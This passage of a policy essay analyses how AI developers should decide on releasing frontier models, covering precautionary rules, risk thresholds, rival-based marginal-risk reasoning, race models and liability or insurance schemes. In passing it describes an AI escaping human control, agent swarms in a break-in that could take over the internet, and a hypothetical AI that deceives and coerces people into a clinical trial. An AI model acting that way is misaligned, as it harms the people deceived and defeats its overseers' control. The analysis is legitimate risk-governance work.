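This works because the evidence is much stronger on one side. If a pandemic were already spreading and the model offered the best hope of a treatment, there could be evidence that both releasing and withholding it would lead to mass deaths, and the rule would give no answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Sunstein that the possible harms of regulating and not regulating are rarely so evenly balanced. The case studies it cites offer only limited support for this because they are about early warnings that officials ignored.

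### Peterson's proof

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle contradicts other requirements of rational choice. One of his theorems concerns a rule under which the option less likely to cause a catastrophe is better, and two options equally likely to cause one are equally good. Suppose releases A and B both carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, but B is more likely to bring large benefits. The two releases are equally good under this rule, even though B is plainly better.

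Someone who favours precaution could avoid this contradiction by using benefits to break ties. But Peterson's other theorem drops the part of the rule about equal risks and adds what he calls the Archimedean condition. Roughly, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for a small fall in the chance of a good outcome. Suppose that cutting the risk of catastrophe by a tenth makes up for a slightly lower chance of curing a disease. The two options are then equally good, but a precautionary rule ranks the one with the lower risk higher.

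Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of Peterson's theorem but disputes its premises. The theorem requires a complete list of possible outcomes, and precaution is most useful when nobody has one, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to damage the ozone layer. Boyer-Kassem also argues that the Archimedean condition assumes ordinary benefits can make up for a greater chance of catastrophe, which a believer in precaution denies.

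A further objection is that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely catastrophe under each option. Suppose release A could cause a catastrophe in one way, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and release B could cause an equally bad one in ten separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000. Peterson's rule favours B even though B's total risk is about five times as high, a result that supporters of precaution should reject.

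Peterson (2017) claimed in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that he could answer every objection, but Boyer-Kassem (2017) still disagreed in a further reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Stewart has since extended the theorems to cases where people can't compare every pair of probabilities or values, which weakens the reply that benefits and catastrophes have no common measure. Gardiner's principle is less vulnerable to this criticism because it applies only when nobody can trust the probabilities. But a developer can't hold both that avoiding catastrophe always comes first and that large benefits can justify slightly more risk. A fixed risk limit is a compromise under which no benefit can justify going ahead above the limit, but the developer can weigh harms and benefits as usual below it.

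### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of fixed risk limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

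Between the two British limits, a firm must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The idea comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Critics say it is vague and can hold back innovation.

In the worked example, switching from wide to staged release costs society $10 billion in benefits. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, it prevents about $1 billion of expected harm, so the cost is ten times the expected harm prevented. If a regulator treated any ratio above three as grossly disproportionate, the developer could choose wide release at this risk but would have to stage the release if the risk were above about 1 in 3,000. The expected-value threshold is higher, at 1 in 996, so ALARP works here like an expected-value calculation that gives extra weight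 to safety.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends keeping AI risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) because even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would otherwise make the severity of the risk look infinite. ALARP directs attention to what each safeguard costs and achieves, but it doesn't solve this problem, because no finite cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite expected loss.

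Limits on the risk to one person also work poorly for catastrophes. If an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone, each person's risk would be at the level that the British nuclear industry considers broadly acceptable, but the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits in a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

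If these limits fell in proportion to the number of deaths, even the most lenient would cap the annual probability of the worked example's catastrophe at about 1 in 700 million under wide release and about 1 in 2.8 million under staged release. A developer facing a risk of 1 in 10,000 would have to hold the model back, and a developer whose model met the limit would have great difficulty proving it.

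Greater benefits can justify a higher risk limit, but Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators had weighed costs and benefits systematically. Most had copied limits from elsewhere. Shipping regulators used company revenue to measure aviation's benefit per death, then applied that ratio to ships. Revenue is a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a scientific advance may earn its developer very little.

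### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to set similar limits, which they call risk thresholds. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. The company would then map the ways the model could contribute to that harm and estimate how capable it would have to be to exceed the limit. That level of ability becomes a capability threshold, which the company can test for.

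Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 100,000 increase in the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. Its analysts might calculate that a model would exceed this limit if it raised novices' success at a key laboratory task from 5 to 20 percent. The company would test for that improvement and add safeguards before releasing any model that produced it. If new evidence showed that other steps in an attack were harder than the analysts assumed, the company could raise the capability threshold without changing the risk it accepts.

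A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate different stages of an attack, so that no assessor estimates the whole risk. They don't want the estimates alone to decide a release, mainly because the estimates are still too unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. For now, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. An estimate above the risk limit could trigger more tests or a report to the board or a regulator, either of which might have the power to stop the release. Koessler and colleagues think regulators would be the most legitimate choice to set the limits.

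Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three of his students have since proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said in 1959 that he had approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than 1 in 3 million, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Tegmark puts the probability at 90 percent for highly advanced AI, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes a method shared by several companies would create political pressure to act on the results.

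Compton's precedent is less reassuring than the number makes it seem. Häggström points out that the physicists who studied the danger ended their report by calling for further work, because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. A calculation for AI would have even less established theory behind it. It would make disagreements between companies easier to see, but the companies would still need to agree on what probability was too high.

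AI developers have not adopted a common numerical limit for catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose most serious threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, with no probability attached. In 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still listed the consistent use of risk criteria across developers as an open problem.

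### A limit per release and a limit on the total

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses "Faust parameter" to mean the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. His own is 2 percent, partly because he hopes that AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns developers not to apply such a figure to each release. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk for 35 releases at 2 percent, each could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700.

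Aviation's limit applies to each flight-hour, so the total risk grows with the amount of flying. If a fleet flew 50 million hours in a year with a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour, it would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one such failure that year. Society can tolerate this because a crash kills a limited number of people and others can learn from it. A limit per hour of AI use would similarly let the total risk rise with every new customer, but the harm could be far larger.

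A limit on the total also lets a company choose where to take its risks. American regulators used to limit each of three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure) to 30 in a million. They replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. An AI developer with a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 could make ten releases at 1 in 100,000 each, or nine at 1 in a million and a more valuable one at about 1 in 11,000. It couldn't get around the limit by splitting a dangerous release into several smaller updates, as it could if the limit applied to each release.

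The developer would have to decide which year to count each harm against. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period suits business planning, but that terrorists might take several years to develop a biological weapon. Counting each harm against the year of the release that made it possible would account for this delay, but would make the risk harder to estimate.

A yearly limit for one company also leaves out the risk from other companies' releases. If five developers each ran an independent risk at a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the public would face a combined risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year, and no developer could reduce that by more than a fifth on its own.

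## Whether a rival's likely release lowers the price

A developer that can't control its competitors' releases may treat them as a reason to go ahead with its own. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, the world will face the danger either way, so the developer should charge itself only for the risk that its own release adds. This is the marginal risk, and its price is

(P₁ − P₀) × L,

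where P₁ is the probability of catastrophe if the developer releases its model, P₀ is the probability if it doesn't, and L is the loss. At a risk of 1 in 500, wide release in the worked example has a social price of $20 billion if there are no rivals, because P₀ is then zero. If a rival's release would create the same 1 in 500 risk anyway, P₁ equals P₀ and the price is zero.

The formula is sound, because an expected-value calculation should compare each option with what would happen otherwise. But P₀ is hard to estimate because it depends on what other companies will do.

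### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B have equivalent models. The risk of catastrophe is 1 in 500 whether one or both release widely, because an attacker needs only one of the models. If either developer releases widely, society gets $10 billion in extra benefits and almost $20 billion in extra expected harm, compared with staged release by both.

A is certain that B will release widely, so it charges itself nothing for the risk. B reasons the same way about A. Both release widely, and society is about $10 billion worse off than if both had staged their releases. Each developer has correctly calculated that its own release adds no risk given the other's, but neither has charged itself for any of the risk they create together.

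The rival's release also reduces the benefits that a developer can claim. If B's model would give society nearly everything that A's would, A's release adds very little. Most of what A gains is revenue that B would otherwise have earned, which is not a gain to society. A developer that discounts the risk because of the rival but still counts the full $10 billion of benefits biases the calculation toward release.

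Suppose A's release would add $1 billion of benefits through lower prices even if B had already released. A's release helps society slightly if B also releases, but costs society about $10 billion if B doesn't. A should release only if it is at least 91 percent sure that B will. If both developers are that sure, both release, and society ends up almost $9 billion worse off than if both had staged. Neither would have a public-spirited reason to release widely if it trusted the other to stage.

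### How large the discount should be

Let p be the risk from A's model alone, q the probability that B releases an equally dangerous model, and ρ the share of A's risk that B's release would create anyway. If A's decision doesn't affect B's, the marginal risk is

p × (1 − qρ).

With p at 1 in 500, the price of A's wide release, in billions of dollars, is:

| Chance that B releases | No overlap | Half the risk overlaps | All the risk overlaps |
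|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Even if A credits itself with all the benefits, wide release is better than staged release only if this price is below about $10 billion. For the price to be that low, B's release must be likely and must create much of the same risk.

Rivals sometimes hold models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview. A competitor that had treated either public release as certain would have been wrong. Even a rival that releases may do so later. If the danger is spread evenly over the two years that defenders need to adapt, and B releases six months after A, then A is responsible for a quarter of the danger. A's marginal risk is then 1 in 2,000, and the price is $5 billion.

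B's model may also be less dangerous than A's. If its risk were only 1 in 2,000, A's release would still add a risk of about 1 in 667, even if all of B's risk overlapped with A's. A may instead argue that its model is safer and will draw users away from B's. This could reduce accidents, but it does less to prevent misuse, because someone planning an attack will choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

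How much the two models' risks overlap depends on the kind of harm. Two models that give the same help with a known weapon create much of the same risk, although the second gives an attacker another set of safeguards to try to break. The risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes overlaps much less, because each model could fail in its own way. If each model has an independent 1 in 500 risk of this kind, the combined risk is almost 1 in 250, so B's release lowers A's price by practically nothing.

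A's release may also make B's more likely. Suppose each model carries an independent risk p, and A's release raises the chance that B releases from 60 to 90 percent. The total risk rises from 0.6p to about 1.9p, so A's marginal risk is about 1.3p, more than the risk of its own model. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being the leading company "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leader can also push its rivals to adopt safer practices.

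### Models of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity between the teams.

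If the teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses

s = Δ/e,

or perfect safety if Δ is larger than e. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a 20 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives an 80 percent chance. Armstrong and his colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. So can information about capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions.

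The risk from a rival's model therefore depends partly on how much competitive pressure the developer puts on the rival, so the developer can't treat that risk as fixed and subtract it from the risk of its own model.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, studies when to release instead of how many precautions to take. Two firms each develop a model whose quality rises over time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first to release gets a share α of the market. A firm that releases at time t earns

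e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × market share,

where r is the discount rate and v(q(t)) is the value to customers of a model of quality q.

In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market. A firm with no rival would wait until time 2.40, when its model reaches 91 percent of the highest possible quality. With two firms, the first release comes at 0.38, when quality is only 32 percent, because releasing then is worth as much as waiting until 2.40 and taking the remaining 30 percent of the market. The best release time for society is 2.64, and releasing at 0.38 causes about 90 times as much harm as releasing at 2.64. By the same formula, a third firm would bring the first release forward to about 0.17.

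Two of Qi's other results don't follow from the paper's model. A compulsory wait between finishing an AI model and releasing it would delay the release without changing quality, because the wait multiplies every firm's earnings by the same factor and so gives none of them a reason to finish earlier. Qi concludes instead that firms would finish earlier to keep their place in the race, making their AI models worse. Qi also has both firms release at 0.38. But a firm that expected its rival to release then would earn about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and only 0.15 by releasing at the same time, so it would wait. A firm hurries in the paper's model because its rival might release first, and that reason disappears once the rival has released.

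In practice, developers soon start another race. Qi reports that OpenAI declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources from other products to respond faster.

The model also assumes that better AI systems do less harm. That is reasonable for faults that more testing would fix, but not for a system that is dangerous because it is good at biology or hacking, since further development could make it more useful to an attacker.

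### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can release too much even if none of them cares about winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes how this happens. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the member who most overestimates the action's value decides for the whole group.

Suppose five developers have equivalent models with a true risk of 1 in 500, which makes staged release best for society. Each has an independent 10 percent chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to release widely. The chance that at least one does so is

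1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent.

With ten developers, it is 65 percent. Once the most optimistic developer has released its model, the others can use the marginal-risk argument to justify releasing theirs, even if they had judged the risk correctly.

A developer can correct for this by asking why nobody else has released. Suppose half of all models are fit for wide release, and each developer's tests give the right answer 90 percent of the time. A developer whose tests indicate that its model is fit should be 90 percent confident that it is. If it then learns that four others independently tested equivalent models and all got the opposite result, the chance that its model is fit falls to about 1 in 730. The others' decisions not to release are weaker evidence if they relied on the same tests or held back for commercial reasons.

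The developers could also decide together. If at least three of the five had to approve a wide release, the chance of wrongly approving this one would be below 1 percent. Requiring all five to agree would make a wrong release even less likely, but one overcautious developer could then block a useful model.

### Clauses about rivals in safety policies

Anthropic made the marginal-risk argument part of its safety policy in February 2026. Until then, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling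 Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that earlier versions had always let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

In the current version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it accepts that this "has not yet arisen". It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

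If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of competitors. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role", the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must all approve the decision.

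These requirements let outsiders challenge the comparison with competitors, but they don't require Anthropic to estimate P₀ or ask whether its own release would hasten a rival's. Saying "unavoidably" also assumes much of what the argument needs to prove. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That fits the formula, because without a rival the marginal risk is the whole risk. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't commit to pausing in them.

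According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one justification for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. A company that can admit a high risk and continue may report risks more honestly, but such a policy also makes it easier to continue.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar clause, which let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition stops companies from undercutting one another indefinitely, but it still lets them all lower their safeguards towards the level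 of the least careful developer. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. It announced a new one in November.

### Slowing down together

An agreement between developers would change P₀. If A knows that B will stage its release, A can no longer treat B's risk as unavoidable and must charge itself the full $20 billion. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

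In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that drew Sacks's reply, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, but that current models were worth studying and an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

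Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so others could check whether it was keeping its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and he wanted the antitrust exemption for these agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Without the other two, a company outside the agreement could still release, and each company inside it could again argue that its own release added little risk.

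By November the proposals had become more specific. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic first tried this for 14 days and also delayed its own work. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed agreed limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

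Any such limit needs a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Armstrong and his colleagues' result suggests that publishing capabilities without an enforceable limit could make the race more dangerous by showing each company how close its rivals are.

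In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei wrote, and Karpf argues that every part of the plan would benefit the company, which could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. Amodei compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing might hope for much better-paid jobs at the company they were checking. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

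Karpf's objection is strongest against voluntary promises. Amodei had already called on governments to make other companies accept evaluators, and in November he outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on speed. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also calls for government intervention alongside collective action. But a law that the leading companies helped design could still protect their lead. An agreement to delay models also restricts competition, which can keep prices high whether or not it makes anyone safer. A regulator would need to set the limits itself and be able to punish companies that broke them, including those that asked for the rules.

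## Ways to make the developer bear the missing cost

Even if rivals agreed to slow down, the developer in the worked example would still bear only $15 million of the $1 billion expected cost of wide release. The rest comes from the $9,850 billion of damage that it could never pay for:

1/10,000 × $9,850 billion = $985 million.

Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make the developer pay all or part of this $985 million. The proposals differ in when the developer pays and who estimates the probability.

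### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would make developers pay for uninsurable risk through lawsuits over smaller accidents. Courts award compensatory damages to make up for a victim's injury and sometimes add punitive damages to punish or deter. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some fall ill and sue. The developer was lucky, because a more cunning system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. Weil would have the developer pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked, in addition to compensation for the injuries.

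Each plaintiff's punitive award would be

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is a reasonable developer's pre-release estimate of the expected harm from outcomes too large for anyone to collect damages. C_P is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and C_T is the total compensation the developer could expect to pay. E_P measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the chance of the injury also halves that risk, and 0.2 if it cuts that risk by only 10 percent. E_A is the average of E_P across all injuries. Someone harmed by the system's deception would receive more than someone harmed by its arithmetic errors, because precautions against deception do more to reduce the catastrophic risk.

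Suppose that, before a wide release, there is a 2 percent chance of a near miss that harms 100 people and does $50 million of damage in total. C_T is then $1 million, and N is $985 million. If E_P equals E_A, a plaintiff with $500,000 of injuries receives $492.5 million in punitive damages, and all 100 together receive $49.25 billion. The developer's expected punitive damages are 2 percent of that total, or $985 million, which equals the missing cost.

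The result depends on setting C_T to the average harm expected before release. Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system actually did, which is easier to measure. In this example that harm is $50 million, so the awards would total $985 million and the developer would expect to pay only $19.7 million.

The plaintiffs must first show that the developer is liable. Under negligence law, they would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody knows how to make these systems safe. Weil wants courts to treat advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, which would make the developer strictly liable. Suing the person who misused the model may not help. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024) that a terrorist group is unlikely to have enough money within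 reach of the courts.

American law also makes the punitive award itself hard to obtain. Courts generally require malice or recklessness, and the due process clause limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, which is 985 to 1 in the example. Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional. Weil largely agrees that judges won't do it on their own. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan (2024) raised an earlier proposal by Polinsky and Shavell to use punitive damages to make up for wrongdoers who escape liability. Weil replied that courts had ignored it even though Polinsky and Shavell were far more prestigious than he was. He has more hope for legislation. A state could drop the malice requirement, and a statute would give companies advance warning,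 which is part of what due process protects.

Juries would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the model is capable of taking it and the chance that it would do so if capable. Adding up the expected harm from these routes gives a lower bound on the total. Trout expects the verdicts to vary so much that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. Weil replies that verdicts can be noisy as long as they are right on average, but this works only for awards the developer can pay in full. If the correct award is $150 billion and juries are equally likely to award $50 billion or $250 billion, a developer with $150 billion pays $100 billion on average.

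A more serious problem is that this method is weakest for the most dangerous models, because the developer can pay only so much. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, accepts that if there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that if there are only ten, they probably can't deter the worst harms. In the worked example, the developer can pay the full charge only if a near miss is at least about 66 times as likely as the catastrophe. The chance of a near miss must therefore be at least 0.66 percent if the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and at least 66 percent if the risk is 1 in 100. If the risk is above about 1 in 66, even a certain near miss would leave part of the cost unpaid.

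Developers could also learn to prevent the small accidents that would reveal the risk, without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil shares this worry and argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that juries should give a lot of weight to E_P, but the weighting has no effect if there is no accident to sue over.

### A state indemnity with a fee

Trout's alternative would charge developers before anything goes wrong. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover losses that private insurers couldn't. A government agency would put a value on each kind of disaster, and a survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. The government couldn't pay anyone after human extinction, but the developer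 would already have paid the fee. Trout accepts that one could equally call the fee a tax on the risk.

At 1 in 10,000, the fee for wide release in the worked example is $985 million. The developer earns $12 billion, so it pays and releases. At 1 in 200, the fee is

1/200 × $9,850 billion = about $49 billion,

far more than the release would earn. Staged release carries no fee, because the developer could pay for the whole $40 billion loss itself, so it stages the release, which is also best for society.

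The fee would make the developer as overcautious as full liability would, because $8 billion of the extra benefit from wide release goes to other people. The developer would give up wide release once the risk passed 1 in 4,980. If the government subtracted that $8 billion from the fee, and paid the developer the difference when the fee was less than $8 billion, the developer's threshold would match society's.

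The fee can influence how a developer releases a model only if it varies with the type of release. A developer that owed the same fee whether it published the weights or kept them private would ignore the fee when choosing between the two. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. That measure is the same however the model is released. Trout criticises the old federal indemnity fees for nuclear plants on similar grounds. The government multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant. For the fee to influence releases, the survey would need separate questions about wide and staged release.

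Experts may put little thought into a survey unless they are rewarded for it, and developers have a good reason to lie. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. If they expect 10 percent of the panel to choose "1 in 1,000" and 25 percent do, everyone who chose it earns a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer has the best chance of being surprisingly common. To stop developers from lowering their own fees, the agency could ignore a developer's answers when calculating what that developer owes. Trout would also have independent experts greatly outnumber developers and would fine anyone who colluded.

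The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but they can still be wrong. If they all believed the risk was 1 in 10,000 when it was 1 in 100, the fee would be a hundredth of what it should be. Weil told Filan that a tax suits carbon dioxide because every tonne does the same damage, whereas nobody can tell before release how dangerous a particular AI system is. If the government could tell, he added, it could decide which systems to allow. Trout thinks a survey would gather more private knowledge than a court or an inspector could, partly because developers could reveal how worried they were without revealing why.

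Weil's juries would have a real accident to study, but they couldn't make full use of it because he wants them to judge what the developer should have believed beforehand. Weil's and Trout's methods therefore depend on much the same guess about N, and Trout's has the advantage of not needing a near miss.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions, and the government pays whatever those contributions don't cover. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, but if one developer gives $4 million, the project gets only $4 million. The formula favours research that several developers find useful but none would fund alone.

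### Nuclear liability under the Price-Anderson Act

The United States has shared out the cost of possible nuclear accidents since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, gives the current amounts:

1. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public.
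2. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion.
3. If a court finds that this may not be enough, each owner can owe up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Above a total of roughly $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing further, and Congress decides whether the victims need more help.

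The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the shared layer as a form of self-insurance by the industry. An owner pays only after an accident, but must pay even if it happened at someone else's plant. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available.

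Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, wants similar rules for AI catastrophes and for accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Liability would be strict and exclusive, so only the developer would owe damages, even if a customer was partly to blame. Insurers could then offer more cover, because they would not risk paying for the same disaster on behalf of several companies. The law would also cap the developer's total liability. Trout argues that a company's wealth caps its liability anyway, so lawmakers can improve matters by setting the legal cap well above that wealth and requiring insurance up to the cap.

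Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But society may need developers to do less when the decision is whether to release a model. With a $200 billion cap and a premium equal to the expected loss, the developer in the worked example would release the model widely at any risk below 1 in 80. Its threshold without insurance was 1 in 55, and society's is 1 in 996.

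Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that capping liability makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims and not to prevent disasters. The worked example supports his argument, since the entire nuclear pool would cover 0.16 percent of the loss. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Catastrophic Liability* that a cap could instead be a reward that persuades AI companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. But a company with a cap has no financial reason to go beyond the standard, however dangerous its model still is.

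### Insurers as regulators

A government could require developers to carry liability insurance and leave insurers to inspect them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers this to the popular idea of licensing private auditors whom the developers would choose and pay. He compares such auditors to the credit-rating agencies that competed for banks' business before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, loses its own money when it approves a dangerous model. Fire insurers likewise had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building, so they backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894.

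Under Weil's scheme, the insurer would review a developer's policy whenever the developer began a major training run or moved from offering a model through an API to publishing its weights. The developer would therefore learn how much publishing the weights would add to its premium before going ahead.

Money is again the difficulty. Weil told Filan that existing policies tend to cover no more than about $10 billion, although his own paper assumed that insurers might cover $1 trillion. In the worked example, a $10 billion policy would move the developer's threshold only from 1 in 55 to 1 in 60. A $1 trillion policy, priced at the expected loss, would move it to about 1 in 555. But if the insurer needed a 5 percent return on its capital, the premium would be at least $50 billion, over four times what wide release earns. Weil says that a developer that can't afford its premium ought to change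 its plans. In this example, however, the developer would have to abandon wide release even of a model that was almost certainly safe, because the premium would hardly depend on how dangerous the model was.

Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, since such a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He expects that the precautions insurers demand against ordinary losses, such as better containment and closer monitoring, would also reduce the extreme risks.

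Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections and conditions more than make up for moral hazard. Trout lists cases in which they didn't. Some insurers charged too little to win customers, and some encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. For AI, Trout recommends a single specialised insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. The law would bar a developer from using a pure captive to meet the insurance requirement.

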